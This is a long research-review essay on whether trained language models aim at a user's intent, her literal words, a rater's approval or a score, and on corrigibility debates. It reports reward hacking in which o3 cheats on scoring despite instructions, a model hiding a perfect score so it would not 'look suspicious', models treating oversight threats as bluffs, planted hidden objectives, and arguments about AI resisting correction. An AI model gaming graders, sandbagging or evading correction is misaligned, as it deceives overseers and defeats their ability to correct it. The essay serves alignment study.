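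It also suggests how developers can make a goal aimed at intent more likely. If a trainer notices that the screenshot hides something and rewards what Dana really wanted, that case multiplies the odds in favour of intent by 99, provided the assistant expected the rater to be fooled.

### Cases that tell the candidates apart

Each oddity in the unusual inbox separates a different pair of candidate goals. The invoice shows whether the assistant follows Dana's intention or her words. The locked newsletter shows whether it cares about the actual result or the screenshot, and the open file shows whether it wants approval or only the record of approval. Hubinger suggests a similar case for the last pair, in which trainers change the values stored in the computer but not the human instructions.

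Trainers could put many such cases into practice inboxes and reward the assistant for keeping the invoice, reporting the locked message and leaving the file alone. To do this reliably, the raters must read Dana's calendar and look in every folder. But an assistant that aims at approval can learn that raters do this, and it will then keep the invoice too. The training rules out the goal "what a rater with a screenshot would approve" but not "what a rater who checks the calendar and every folder would approve". Adding another check rules out that second goal but not a version of it that takes the new check into account.

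Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, use the term reward-seeking for a model letting its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. One reason they give why more varied training may not remove it is that a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants gets full reward, so training has nothing to penalise. However, the better the checks are, the less harm the surviving rival goal can do, because it departs from Dana's intentions only where every check would miss the difference. That might leave very little room for harm when the system manages an inbox, but it would leave much more when no human can follow the system's work.

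Developers can also test a system on separating cases without training it on them. Kokotajlo suggests honeypots, situations in which the system would actually earn a high score for something that plainly violates its specification. A system that commits the violation is probably pursuing the score, while one that refuses may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

Højmark and colleagues try to avoid this problem by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of a model on different invented documents about what people prefer. In Dana's case, one copy would read that raters like short replies while she likes long ones, and the other would read the reverse. Both copies would then write replies with no mention of anyone's preferences. Comparing the lengths of those replies would show whether the model follows what it believes Dana likes or what it believes raters like. Nobody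 has to know which reply is better. When the researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through its training, the model often followed what it believed the grader preferred.

The method compares only the preferences that the documents describe. It could show that the assistant favors Dana's preferences over the raters' without showing whether the assistant serves what she intends or what she says she likes. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something that can vary by type of task, so a model that follows users in ordinary chat might follow the grader when it writes code. Developers would have to repeat the test in each setting where they planned to rely on the result.

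## What experiments show about the goals of trained language models

A language model that does what a user wants may be aiming at what she intends, what she literally said, a rater's approval or a high score. Researchers have found some cases where these goals lead to different actions, and have designed others.

### A pointer to the rater

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit the preferences of reward models, which are networks that score answers in place of human raters. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the training gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that they score recipes higher for containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Marks and colleagues trained the model to act on some of these beliefs, and it then also acted on others left out of that training.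 One omitted belief was that reward models score Spanish answers higher for containing a colour word.

If the model had only picked up separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, nothing would have led it to start mentioning colours in Spanish. A goal such as "whatever reward models like" explains the result, because the model can look up each new preference among its beliefs. It behaved as if it had a pointer goal that picked out the rater. But the researchers had given the model those beliefs and rewarded it for using them, so the experiment shows that a language model can have such a pointer, not that ordinary training produces one.

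Højmark and colleagues used their invented documents to look for the same goal in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to have it. They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version on documents in which two parties disagreed about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The parties were an automated grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, EU law. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more strongly with the grader, whichever party it disagreed with. When the disagreement was between any two of the other parties, the results changed much less from version to version.

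The researchers then tested a conflict over honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise in 87% of runs if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. When the preferences in the documents were swapped, the rate was 9%. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

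These results suggest that the model aims to satisfy the rater rather than to do what the developers intended, and that more reinforcement learning strengthens this preference. They don't show whether the model aims at the rater's approval or the recorded score, because the grader in the documents is a program that produces both. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on a set of more realistic exercises, possibly because the model recalled the invented documents less often there.

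Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please OpenAI's leaders and one to please users. The method correctly identified the first two, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing preference for the grader, but the result means that the method could miss a weak pointer to users.

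An earlier version of the method changed only one party's preference at a time. It failed because a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leaders must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, if Dana's assistant wrote shorter replies after learning that raters like them, it might be trying to please the raters, or it might be trying to please Dana and have inferred that Dana shares their taste.

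### Cheating on tasks the model understands

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has found models doing things they know the user does not want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that get high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task. When METR asked o3 for a fast program to add up numbers, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it.

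METR reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a larger set of software tasks. All 39 RE-Bench cases came from three tasks, and o3 cheated in all 21 runs of one of them. METR thinks the rates may differ because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, or because the RE-Bench tasks are harder. The counts may be too low, since each of METR's two ways of finding suspicious runs missed some cases that the other caught.

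METR also asked o3 whether its plan for the adding program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR then added various instructions to the prompt for the task on which o3 always cheated, and ran each version 20 times.

| Added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
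| Nothing | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the result against Alzheimer's disease | 14 |

With so few runs, the differences between these numbers could be chance. But under every instruction, o3 planned to cheat in most runs. Following the user's intention or her words can't explain this, because her words now ruled out cheating. Aiming for a high score explains it better. An assistant can therefore infer Dana's intention correctly, tell her what it is when she asks, and still act against it.

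It is less clear that a high score was o3's goal. METR points out that its tests give the model no reward, so o3 probably learned to cheat in training. It may have learned to seek high scores in general, or only a set of tricks that worked there. METR also considers whether o3 treats such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are allowed. The medical version of the prompt counts against this, but METR admits o3 could probably tell the scenario was contrived.

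More capable models have not stopped cheating. METR (2026) detected it more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. This made it hard to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure robust and adds that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. The OpenAI agents involved in the July hacking of Hugging Face were trying to get the program that scored them to accept cheating, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research.

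One case suggests that a model was aiming for a rater's approval rather than the score itself. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, which gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model aiming only for the highest score would have had no reason to do this. Claude Mythos was considering how a person would judge the result, though a single transcript doesn't show how often it did so.

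### Reasoning about how the task is scored

Models also write about their graders in their reasoning before they answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tracked this through the same training run of o3 and found that the model reasoned more and more about how its tasks were scored or monitored. The increase also appeared in tests where the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain it. The model's behavior did not always change as a result. In one test, o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

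*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests models when the reward conflicts with the user's instruction. The model receives an instruction about which number to output, along with a hint that a different number earns the reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model, even when the hint was in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, which it decoded in its reasoning. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning, and in some runs it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

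Here the model pursues the score over both the words of the instruction and the stated intention. But the instruction and the hint contradict each other, so the model has to guess what the exercise is about. According to the post, the test partly measures which interpretation the model tends to choose and how that changes with training. The released o3 followed the hint less often after safety training. Commenters disagree about whether that training changed the model's motives or made it better at noticing traps.

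### Permission to take the shortcut

The instructions developers give a model during training partly determine what it learns from a shortcut. Suppose Dana's assistant hides the locked newsletter from the screenshot that raters see, and they approve. If Dana's instruction was to clear the inbox, this rewards the assistant for preferring the raters' approval to her intention. If her instruction was to make the screenshot look empty by any means, an assistant that serves her would also hide the newsletter, so the reward no longer favours a pointer to the raters.

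Two groups tested this idea, which they call inoculation prompting, in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on programming solutions that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. Some training prompts asked for that kind of solution. The researchers then removed the request and tested the model on new problems. It cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, it solved more problems than it had before training, although every solution in its training data was a cheat. Unrelated requests, such as not to write in another programming language, worked much worse.

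Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) show in *Inoculation Prompting* how selective the effect can be. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. If the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. If the prompts mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

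Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this, while the model still learned to write insecure code. They suggest that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. In one experiment that supports this explanation, a prompt that relied on an invented fact worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact.

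Both groups had the models copy given answers, so no grader was scoring them. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, covers the more realistic case in which reinforcement learning rewards the cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that learning to cheat can make a model misbehave in other situations, and that inoculation prompting partly prevents this. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on a version of o3 from its capabilities training and found no such misbehaviour. The two results are compatible because o3 had rarely succeeded in cheating during that part of its training.

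Inoculation is unreliable in practice. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to agree with users' answers to maths problems. Telling it in training to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct reduced this habit, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective. In a later summary, Anthropic reported that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

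The unwanted behaviour can also come back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used training that led models to identify as Hitler. Models trained with one inoculation prompt never did so in ordinary use, but did so 90% of the time when the prompt was present. Models trained with another prompt still gave misaligned answers to general questions 6% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. Asking the inoculated models to play a helpful, honest and harmless assistant made misaligned answers much more common. Nobody had asked for those answers, so the models had not simply learned to do what the prompt said.

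Still, these experiments matter for the proxy objection because the same training answers lead to different later behaviour depending on the instructions that accompany them. Developers can therefore influence what a model learns from a flawed reward without getting better at judging its answers. But they need to know about the flaw before they can give the model permission to exploit it.

### Working out what people meant

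Models also often do things that a user wanted but did not ask for. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant to turn on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment. She may still need to hear from her emergency contacts, so silencing the phone completely would follow her instruction but could defeat her purpose. *π-Bench* (2026) builds unstated requirements like this into longer office tasks. It records whether the agent works out each one, asks about it, or has to wait for a simulated user to state it.

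*AURA* (2026) tested agents on 100 questions that hid a need behind a simple request, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it addressed that need. An agent that answered only the literal question averaged 0.22. An ordinary agent, with no special step for working out the user's intention, averaged 0.73, and one with such a step averaged 0.80. In a further test, the advantage of that step almost disappeared when the researchers removed the worked examples that came with it. The larger gap, between the literal agent and the ordinary one, shows that a language model can go well beyond a user's words without a special procedure.

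An agent often already has the evidence it needs to infer what a user wants. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), people read records of tasks that began with incomplete instructions. They judged that an agent could have inferred about 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. For the rest, it would have had to ask or wait. The figure is an estimate of how much agents could infer, and doesn't show that they actually do so.

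These results are better explained by models aiming at what people intend than at the literal wording, but models aiming at approval could produce the same results. A model judged the answers in *AURA* and gave high marks for finding the hidden need. Under OpenAI's written rules, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), models should also consider the intention behind an instruction, so training has probably rewarded doing so.

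The wording of an instruction can also affect whether models follow it. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), six models had to use a certain word exactly once. They complied 77% of the time when the instruction was phrased as a positive requirement, but only 44% of the time when it told them to avoid any other number of uses, mostly because they left the word out. Both versions ask for the same thing, so a model that reliably followed either the user's intention or the literal meaning of the instruction would do equally well on both. The failures therefore look more like misreading than pursuit of a different goal.

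Models that grade other models have similar trouble. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked six models to apply written rules to customer-support conversations in Korean. In 36 cases, the client only hinted at a situation that called for an exception. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of the verdicts followed the literal reading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the cases literally 78% of the time when the rules were in Korean and 65% when they were in English. If developers used judges like these to score an assistant during training, it could score lower for understanding a hint and acting on it. Training would then push it towards following the user's words, even if its developers wanted it to serve the user's intention.

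### Why behaviour and self-report are not enough

Experiments with conflicting preferences work only if the model doesn't recognise the test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, gpt-5.5 treats the conflict between grader and user as a test and chooses the user's preferred style. A model that does this may care about the user, or it may have guessed what the testers want to see. METR has a similar worry about cheating. It was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to detect, and says that if it sees much less misbehaviour in future models, they may have learned to avoid detection.

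A model that clearly follows the grader may want approval for its own sake, or it may be a Pascal, which seeks approval to protect some other goal. Both kinds think about reward equally often. Some people thought the late version of o3 simply wanted reward on its current task. In a comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, its author answers that "we can't tell what it is". Questions testing the model's honesty did not help, because it reasoned at length about what the people asking wanted it to think.

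Asking the model about its goal has the same weakness. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an assistant that serves Dana would say so 99% of the time when asked, while one that seeks approval would claim to serve her 95% of the time, because raters like that answer. If the assistant says it serves Dana, the odds that it does so rather than seeking approval rise by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If it admits that it doesn't, those odds fall by a factor of five. For the same reason, o3's statement that its plan went against the user's intention is much more informative than a denial would have been.

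A model's written reasoning is better evidence than its answers to questions, but it can leave things out. In a test where o3 must decide whether to falsify records, OpenAI found reasoning about graders in 55% of runs at the end of capabilities training and in 3% of the released model's runs. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 95% to under 1%. The released model may behave well for good reasons, or it may still reason about graders without writing it down. OpenAI says it is working on ways to tell the difference.

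### What interpretability adds

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network, often using a probe, a simple program that learns to read a particular piece of information from the network's internal activity. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used probes to look for what the sender of a message was trying to achieve. The probes detected this information in all six models tested, even when the message didn't state the aim and the model had to infer it. Three of the six still responded only to the literal content. The paper suggests that some models may be less inclined to offer feedback, so a model that fails to act on an intention isn't necessarily less capable.

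This resembles METR's finding about o3, but it doesn't depend on the model's answers to questions. It also rules out misunderstanding as an explanation for a literal response. But a probe shows only that the model contains the information, which an assistant would also need in order to deceive Dana.

Researchers can test whether a model uses information about its grader by changing that information inside the network and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic doing this with Claude Fable 5. Weakening the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training, which shows that the model was using that information. Anthropic also found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even though the prompt did not mention grading and the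 model never wrote about it.

*Diff Mining* compares a model before and after fine-tuning by measuring changes in the probability of each possible next word. Applied to a model with the 52 false beliefs about reward models, it picked out words such as "chocolate". The word "AI" was also near the top of its list, which pointed to the beliefs' common theme. The method worked even though the model had been further trained to hide these beliefs. But it detected the supposed preference for colour words only when run on Spanish or multilingual text, so an auditor could miss part of a goal by testing on the wrong text.

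For Dana's assistant, the most informative experiment would change its representation of what she wants while leaving its representation of the raters alone, and then do the reverse. If only the first change affected what it did with her mail, that would be strong evidence for a pointer to her intention in that setting. Researchers would need to find the two representations and change them separately, which may be difficult if the assistant usually represents Dana and the raters as wanting the same things. Even then, the experiment would not show whether the assistant valued her wishes for their own sake. OpenAI also warns that training a model against a probe that reads its representations may teach it to avoid detection, and the probe would then no longer be a useful test.

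## Whether an agent with a flawed pointer would let it be corrected

Behaviour, self-reports and probes all leave some doubt about whether an assistant's pointer picks out what Dana intends. But an assistant aimed roughly at her intentions might help her find the remaining errors. The doubt would then matter less, because training would not have to rule out every rival goal.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

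Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, makes the best-known case that an agent with a flawed pointer would let people correct it. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes and stay in control. His agent serves its overseer's short-term preferences, which include being able to correct it. When she presses the off button, it turns off because that is what she wants at that moment. Its reason to stop doesn't depend on being uncertain about her goals, so it still has that reason after learning more about them.

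Christiano thinks an agent needs only rough knowledge of people to let them correct it. It doesn't need an accurate model of Dana to predict that she wants it to stop when she presses the button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. He also expects that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing the plan, so an agent clever enough to deceive her would know she objects.

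Christiano argues that most agents designing a successor would give it their own goals, including any errors. But an agent that wants what its overseer wants, and knows it understands this only approximately, also knows she would like the approximation to improve, so it would build a successor that serves her better. Many slightly wrong starting points would therefore lead to the same good result. Christiano calls this range of starting points a broad basin of attraction. He compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, instead of along a balance beam.

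Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would ruin it, and that an agent that learns to be corrigible in training may not be corrigible in unfamiliar situations. He also thinks the argument fails for an agent that shares people's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. A slight difference in values would make that agent and its overseer adversaries. He says this can also happen in assistance games when the model of the human is wrong.

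Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defends a more modest version. He doubts that a perfect pointer to human values exists, because he doesn't think there is one right answer to what those values are. He expects training to produce a pointer good enough that the agent does useful work and lets people correct it. If such an agent suddenly became far more capable, its errors could do great harm. But Shah hopes that people, with help from other AI systems, can improve the pointer as the agent's abilities grow.

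### A toy model of the error

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what this hope requires. Let *eₙ* be the size of the pointer's error after *n* rounds of correction. Each round multiplies the old error by *r* and adds a new error *c*, which comes with the agent's new abilities:

$$e_{n+1} = r\,e_n + c$$

If each round of correction halves the error and then adds 0.1, an error of 1 falls to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, and eventually settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the agent resists correction so strongly that each round instead multiplies the error by 1.2 before adding 0.1, an error of 0.2 grows to 0.34, then 0.51, then 0.71, and keeps growing.

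There is a basin with an edge if the agent resists correction more when it is more wrong. Suppose *r* = 0.5 + 0.5*e*, so that a nearly correct agent helps with repairs and a very wrong one obstructs them. Any starting error below about 0.72 then moves towards 0.28, while any larger error grows. If faster development adds more than 0.125 per round instead of 0.1, the error grows from every starting point, because new mistakes arrive faster than anyone can repair them.

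Nobody has measured *r* for a real system, and the two sides expect different values. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which sets out MIRI's view, argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its current goal if the goal stays the same, so a sufficiently smart AI with slightly wrong goals has a reason to stop developers from improving its goals and to look for ways around their safeguards. Christiano replies that this doesn't apply to an agent that serves a person who wants to be able to change it. Both arguments can be right, about different errors. An error stays small if it leaves the agent willing to accept correction, and may grow if it damages that willingness.

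### Whether the agent can see its error as an error

Suppose Dana tells her assistant that she wants it retrained. The assistant judges this request by its current pointer, so its response depends on what is wrong with that pointer.

| What is wrong | How her request looks to the assistant | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| It serves Dana but has a wrong idea of what she wants | Evidence that it has misunderstood her | Accepts |
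| Its human model treats her protests as slips | Possibly another slip | May carry on as before |
| It serves whoever is at the keyboard | An order from its principal | Accepts, but would also accept a thief's order |
| It serves the raters' approval | Important only if the raters would approve | Accepts as long as they side with her |
| It serves what she would want after ten years of reflection | The opinion of someone who has not reflected yet | May resist for her own good |

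Christiano's argument works best for the first kind of mistake, where the assistant's goal refers to the right thing but its estimate of that thing is wrong. A better estimate would serve its goal, so it has a reason to help. In the other cases the pointer itself is wrong, and a better estimate doesn't fix it. An assistant that aims at the raters' approval has a reason to predict the raters more accurately, but doing so brings it no closer to what Dana intends.

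This is why Hubinger thinks a pointer has to be exactly right. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Luther has a misprinted Bible, and however well he reads it, he won't find an instruction to exchange it. Someone who knows about the misprint has to replace the book, and Luther has to let them.

But an agent can let people fix an error that it doesn't recognise as one. The assistant that serves whoever is at the keyboard has the wrong principal and doesn't see this as a mistake, yet it would still accept retraining from Dana while she was sitting there. So the pointer only has to specify correctly who may change it and what counts as a request to do so. The designers have to find any other errors themselves, because the agent won't report them.

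### When testing stops finding errors

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, doubts that designers would find enough of the flaws. He compares developers to a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder soon fixes the leaks and drag that show up on the lake. To find the faults that only a storm would reveal, the builder needs a theory of how storms, salt and rust differ from anything on the lake. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped with perhaps ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives.

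Gillen uses human psychology to show how a flaw could pass every early test. A person may behave well out of habit, then examine the habit and decide to drop it. Another may ask himself what a mentor would say, but only about subjects where he thinks the mentor knows more than he does. As he learns, he consults the mentor less and eventually stops. Dana's assistant could likewise defer to her only where she knows more. It would then look perfectly deferential in its first month, when she knows more than it does about every client.

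An assistant with this flaw may be willing to help its developers, but it can't report a change of motive that hasn't happened yet. Like the developers, it can only speculate about its future motives. After the change, it may no longer want to tell the developers. Gillen adds that the easiest way to remove bad behaviour from a neural network is to train it on examples of that behaviour. This may remove the cause, or it may only teach the network to pass the test.

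To include this difficulty in the toy model, suppose the error has a visible part that starts at 0.8 and a hidden part that starts at 0.2. Each round halves the visible part, leaves the hidden part alone, and then adds 0.05 to each. After ten rounds, the visible part has fallen to about 0.1, so the tests look excellent, but the hidden part has risen to 0.7.

A commenter on Gillen's post asks why there couldn't be an intermediate period when the AI has begun to notice that something is wrong and still wants to report it. Gillen accepts that this can happen. An assistant's opinion of how much Dana knows might change slowly enough for it to warn her. Another commenter points out that people who lose their religious faith often do so in stages, with growing suspicions. Gillen agrees that the analogy is decent, but he expects an AI with far more ways of improving itself to change its habits faster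 than people do.

He also agrees that each repaired fault improves the odds, but he thinks the benefit soon runs out and that the approach is almost certain to fail. He bases this on imagining designs for an intelligent system and counting the flaws that testing would miss. He admits that someone who sets out to imagine flaws may come up with many very unlikely ones. His argument is a good reason not to trust clean test results from an AI that is about to become much more capable, but it is little help in estimating how many serious flaws would remain. It also matters less for a system that keeps working in conditions like those it was tested in. An assistant that only ever sorts mail, and never redesigns itself, will meet few situations that its developers couldn't have tried first.

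### Making correctability the only goal

If everything depends on the agent's willingness to accept correction, developers could make that willingness the whole goal. Max Harms of MIRI has developed this idea. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training models whose single overriding aim is to keep a designated principal able to understand, correct and control them. Such a model would do the useful work its principal told it to do, because her instructions are one of the ways she controls it.

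This is different from serving her wishes. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. An assistant that served her wishes might well do this, assuming she would be pleased. Potham and Harms count it as a failure, because the agent pursued something other than her control and produced a result she didn't expect. If the agent finds the refrigerator door open, it may close it, because nobody can unspoil the food, but it should tell her in case she had a reason for leaving it open.

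Harms wants correctability to be the only goal because any other goal gives the agent something to protect. Suppose developers also train an agent to be ethical and get the ethics slightly wrong. The agent then has a reason, by its own ethical standards, to stop the developers from changing it. Harms makes a similar criticism of Christiano's version, where the agent accepts correction because people want it to. If the agent gave too much weight to happiness, it might see that admitting this would lead people to fix it, and that the result would be worse by its current standards.

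The proposal still contains a pointer, because the agent has to identify the principal and work out what would leave her in control. Harms considers identifying the principal a weak point. An agent that mistook Dana's future, wiser self for its principal might defend itself against the present Dana. Working out what would leave her in control is also difficult, because an assistant could keep Dana formally in charge while telling her so much about each decision that she approved everything without reading it.

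Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that correctability conflicts with what an agent learns as it becomes more capable. Practice at almost any difficult task teaches it to protect itself and its plans from interference. Developers would be asking it to make an exception for one person, and he expects that exception to fail in unfamiliar situations. Harms considers this perhaps the best argument against his own proposal. In 2024 he wrote that he knew of no experiment demonstrating the effect, and suggested that it should be visible in today's less capable systems if it is real.

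Gillen finds a different tension in the proposal. The agent and its principal would design the next version together, and only the principal's wishes would keep the agent from making that version uncorrectable. The agent would therefore have an incentive to let her make certain mistakes. To prevent this, Harms relies on the agent having a strong aversion to manipulating her, which developers would also have to get right.

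Obedience to a dangerous principal is also dangerous. In Potham and Harms's examples, an agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust has failed, because it is pursuing something other than its principal's control. To deal with misuse, they want audits, liability rules, certified principals and some technical limits that hold whatever the principal says. Those limits could not be part of the agent's goal, since a model that valued them for their own sake would have a second goal to defend.

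### A formula that rewarded ruin

Harms also tried to express correctability as a quantity for an agent to maximise, and later found a disastrous mistake in it. The idea was to measure a person's power by how much better things go, by some set of values, when her actions express those values than when they express others. In a simplified form,

$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\left[\,v(f(v',v)) - v(f(v',v'))\,\right]$$

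Here *v* and *v′* are two sets of values drawn at random, and *v*(...) is how good an outcome is according to *v*. The agent chooses *f*, which gives the outcome for each combination of the values a person really has (first position) and the values her actions express (second position). The second term was meant to be a baseline that would give zero power to someone whose actions made no difference.

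Suppose Dana is equally likely to want her old mail kept or deleted, and that getting her way is worth 1 and not getting it 0. An agent that always does what her actions express scores 0 when *v* and *v′* are the same, because the two terms cancel, and 1 − 0 = 1 when they differ, so its average is 0.5.

A second agent obeys only when her actions don't match her real values. When they match, it wrecks her computer, which is worth −10 by either set of values. If *v* and *v′* are the same, the terms still cancel. If they differ, the first term is 1 and the second is −10, so the agent scores 11. Its average is 5.5, so the formula ranks it far above the obedient agent. In practice, people's actions usually match their values, so this agent would usually do damage.

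Harms withdrew the formula, and says that none of the researchers who read his work had noticed the problem. He still thinks correctability is the best target. But the mistake makes it seem less likely that someone could simply write down the right pointer, because this one was short, looked reasonable and came from someone trying to be careful. He now also agrees with Gillen that talk of a basin hides how fragile the process is. An agent that behaves almost correctly may still need a completely different design to behave correctly, and a change that large could take it out of the basin.

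Experiments could settle some of this, but hardly any exist. Potham and Harms propose training models of different sizes, from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to see whether models stay correctable as they get larger. In one test, the principal would tell a model how to treat users and later give it a conflicting order, to see which it followed. The training text would use an invented word, "anapartistic", instead of "corrigibility", which models associate with ethics and with balancing several people's interests. They report no results. Wilbin, who interviewed Harms in October 2025, notes that essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs, had followed from the proposal.

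### Following instructions

Seth Herd, who also writes on alignment, prefers a target closer to what developers already train for. He wants an agent whose main goal is to follow its principal's instructions as she means them. It would check that it had understood her before doing anything important, a strategy he calls "do what I mean and check". Dana's assistant would list the 200 messages it proposed to delete and ask whether that was what she meant.

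Herd argues that an approximate understanding is enough for the goal of following instructions, and that language models already have one. If developers try to give an AI the right values and narrowly miss, it will pursue the wrong values and may correct itself only towards those. If they try to make it follow instructions and narrowly miss, Dana can still order the agent to explain its goals, report anything odd about itself or shut down, and then use the answers to fix it.

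Herd's target depends more than Harms's on Dana asking the right questions, because an agent that only follows instructions needn't volunteer that it has a flaw. She can give it a standing instruction to report flaws, but that helps only with those it can recognise. Herd also acknowledges that his approach leaves fallible and sometimes selfish people in charge of very powerful systems, and that several of them could come into conflict.

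He has since become more pessimistic about repair. In a comment on Gillen's post, he agrees that there "really isn't much of a basin". He still expects an AI of roughly human ability to be a real help if it believes it is aligned, or behaves as if it were. But he thinks it could quickly turn against its developers once it realises that its goals differ from theirs, or meets very unfamiliar conditions. An instruction to report its goals is therefore useful until then but unreliable afterwards.

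### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret ordinary requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider their underlying aims and unstated standards. It also wants Claude to have good values of its own, while giving very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not use lies, sabotage or escape to avoid retraining or shutdown.

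Anthropic wants Claude to accept oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning, mainly because training is imperfect. A model could end up with bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct this. If training does produce this priority, it addresses the case where an agent is no longer uncertain.

Harms advises against this mixture of goals. Anthropic considered training a model to care only about conforming to some outside authority, but decided against it. Anthropic argues that if the model ever stopped conforming, it would have no other values to restrain it, and that training for obedience might also produce other, unwanted traits.

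OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for how models should behave, is closer to Herd's target. The September 2025 version ranks instructions by who gave them, with OpenAI's own rules above those of developers and users, and asks the model to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. The model may not adopt goals beyond those its instructions imply. OpenAI rules out self-preservation, avoiding shutdown and gathering resources as ends in themselves. The Model Spec even tells the model not to try to benefit humanity directly unless someone instructs it to. OpenAI wants to limit how far a model pursues such a goal on its own initiative, partly because unintended goals might emerge during training.

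These documents describe what the companies want, but training has to instill it in the model. A model that graders reward for accepting correction may learn to value correction, or it may learn what acceptance looks like to a grader. The o3 experiments are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

Harms and Anthropic also make different predictions about a model whose training has gone slightly wrong. Harms expects the model to resist correction of its faulty ethics, while Anthropic worries more about a model with nothing else to guide it when its obedience fails. Researchers could test these predictions by training one small model on each plan, planting the same mistaken belief about the principal in both, and then trying to correct it. They would have to attempt the correction when the models had something to gain by refusing.
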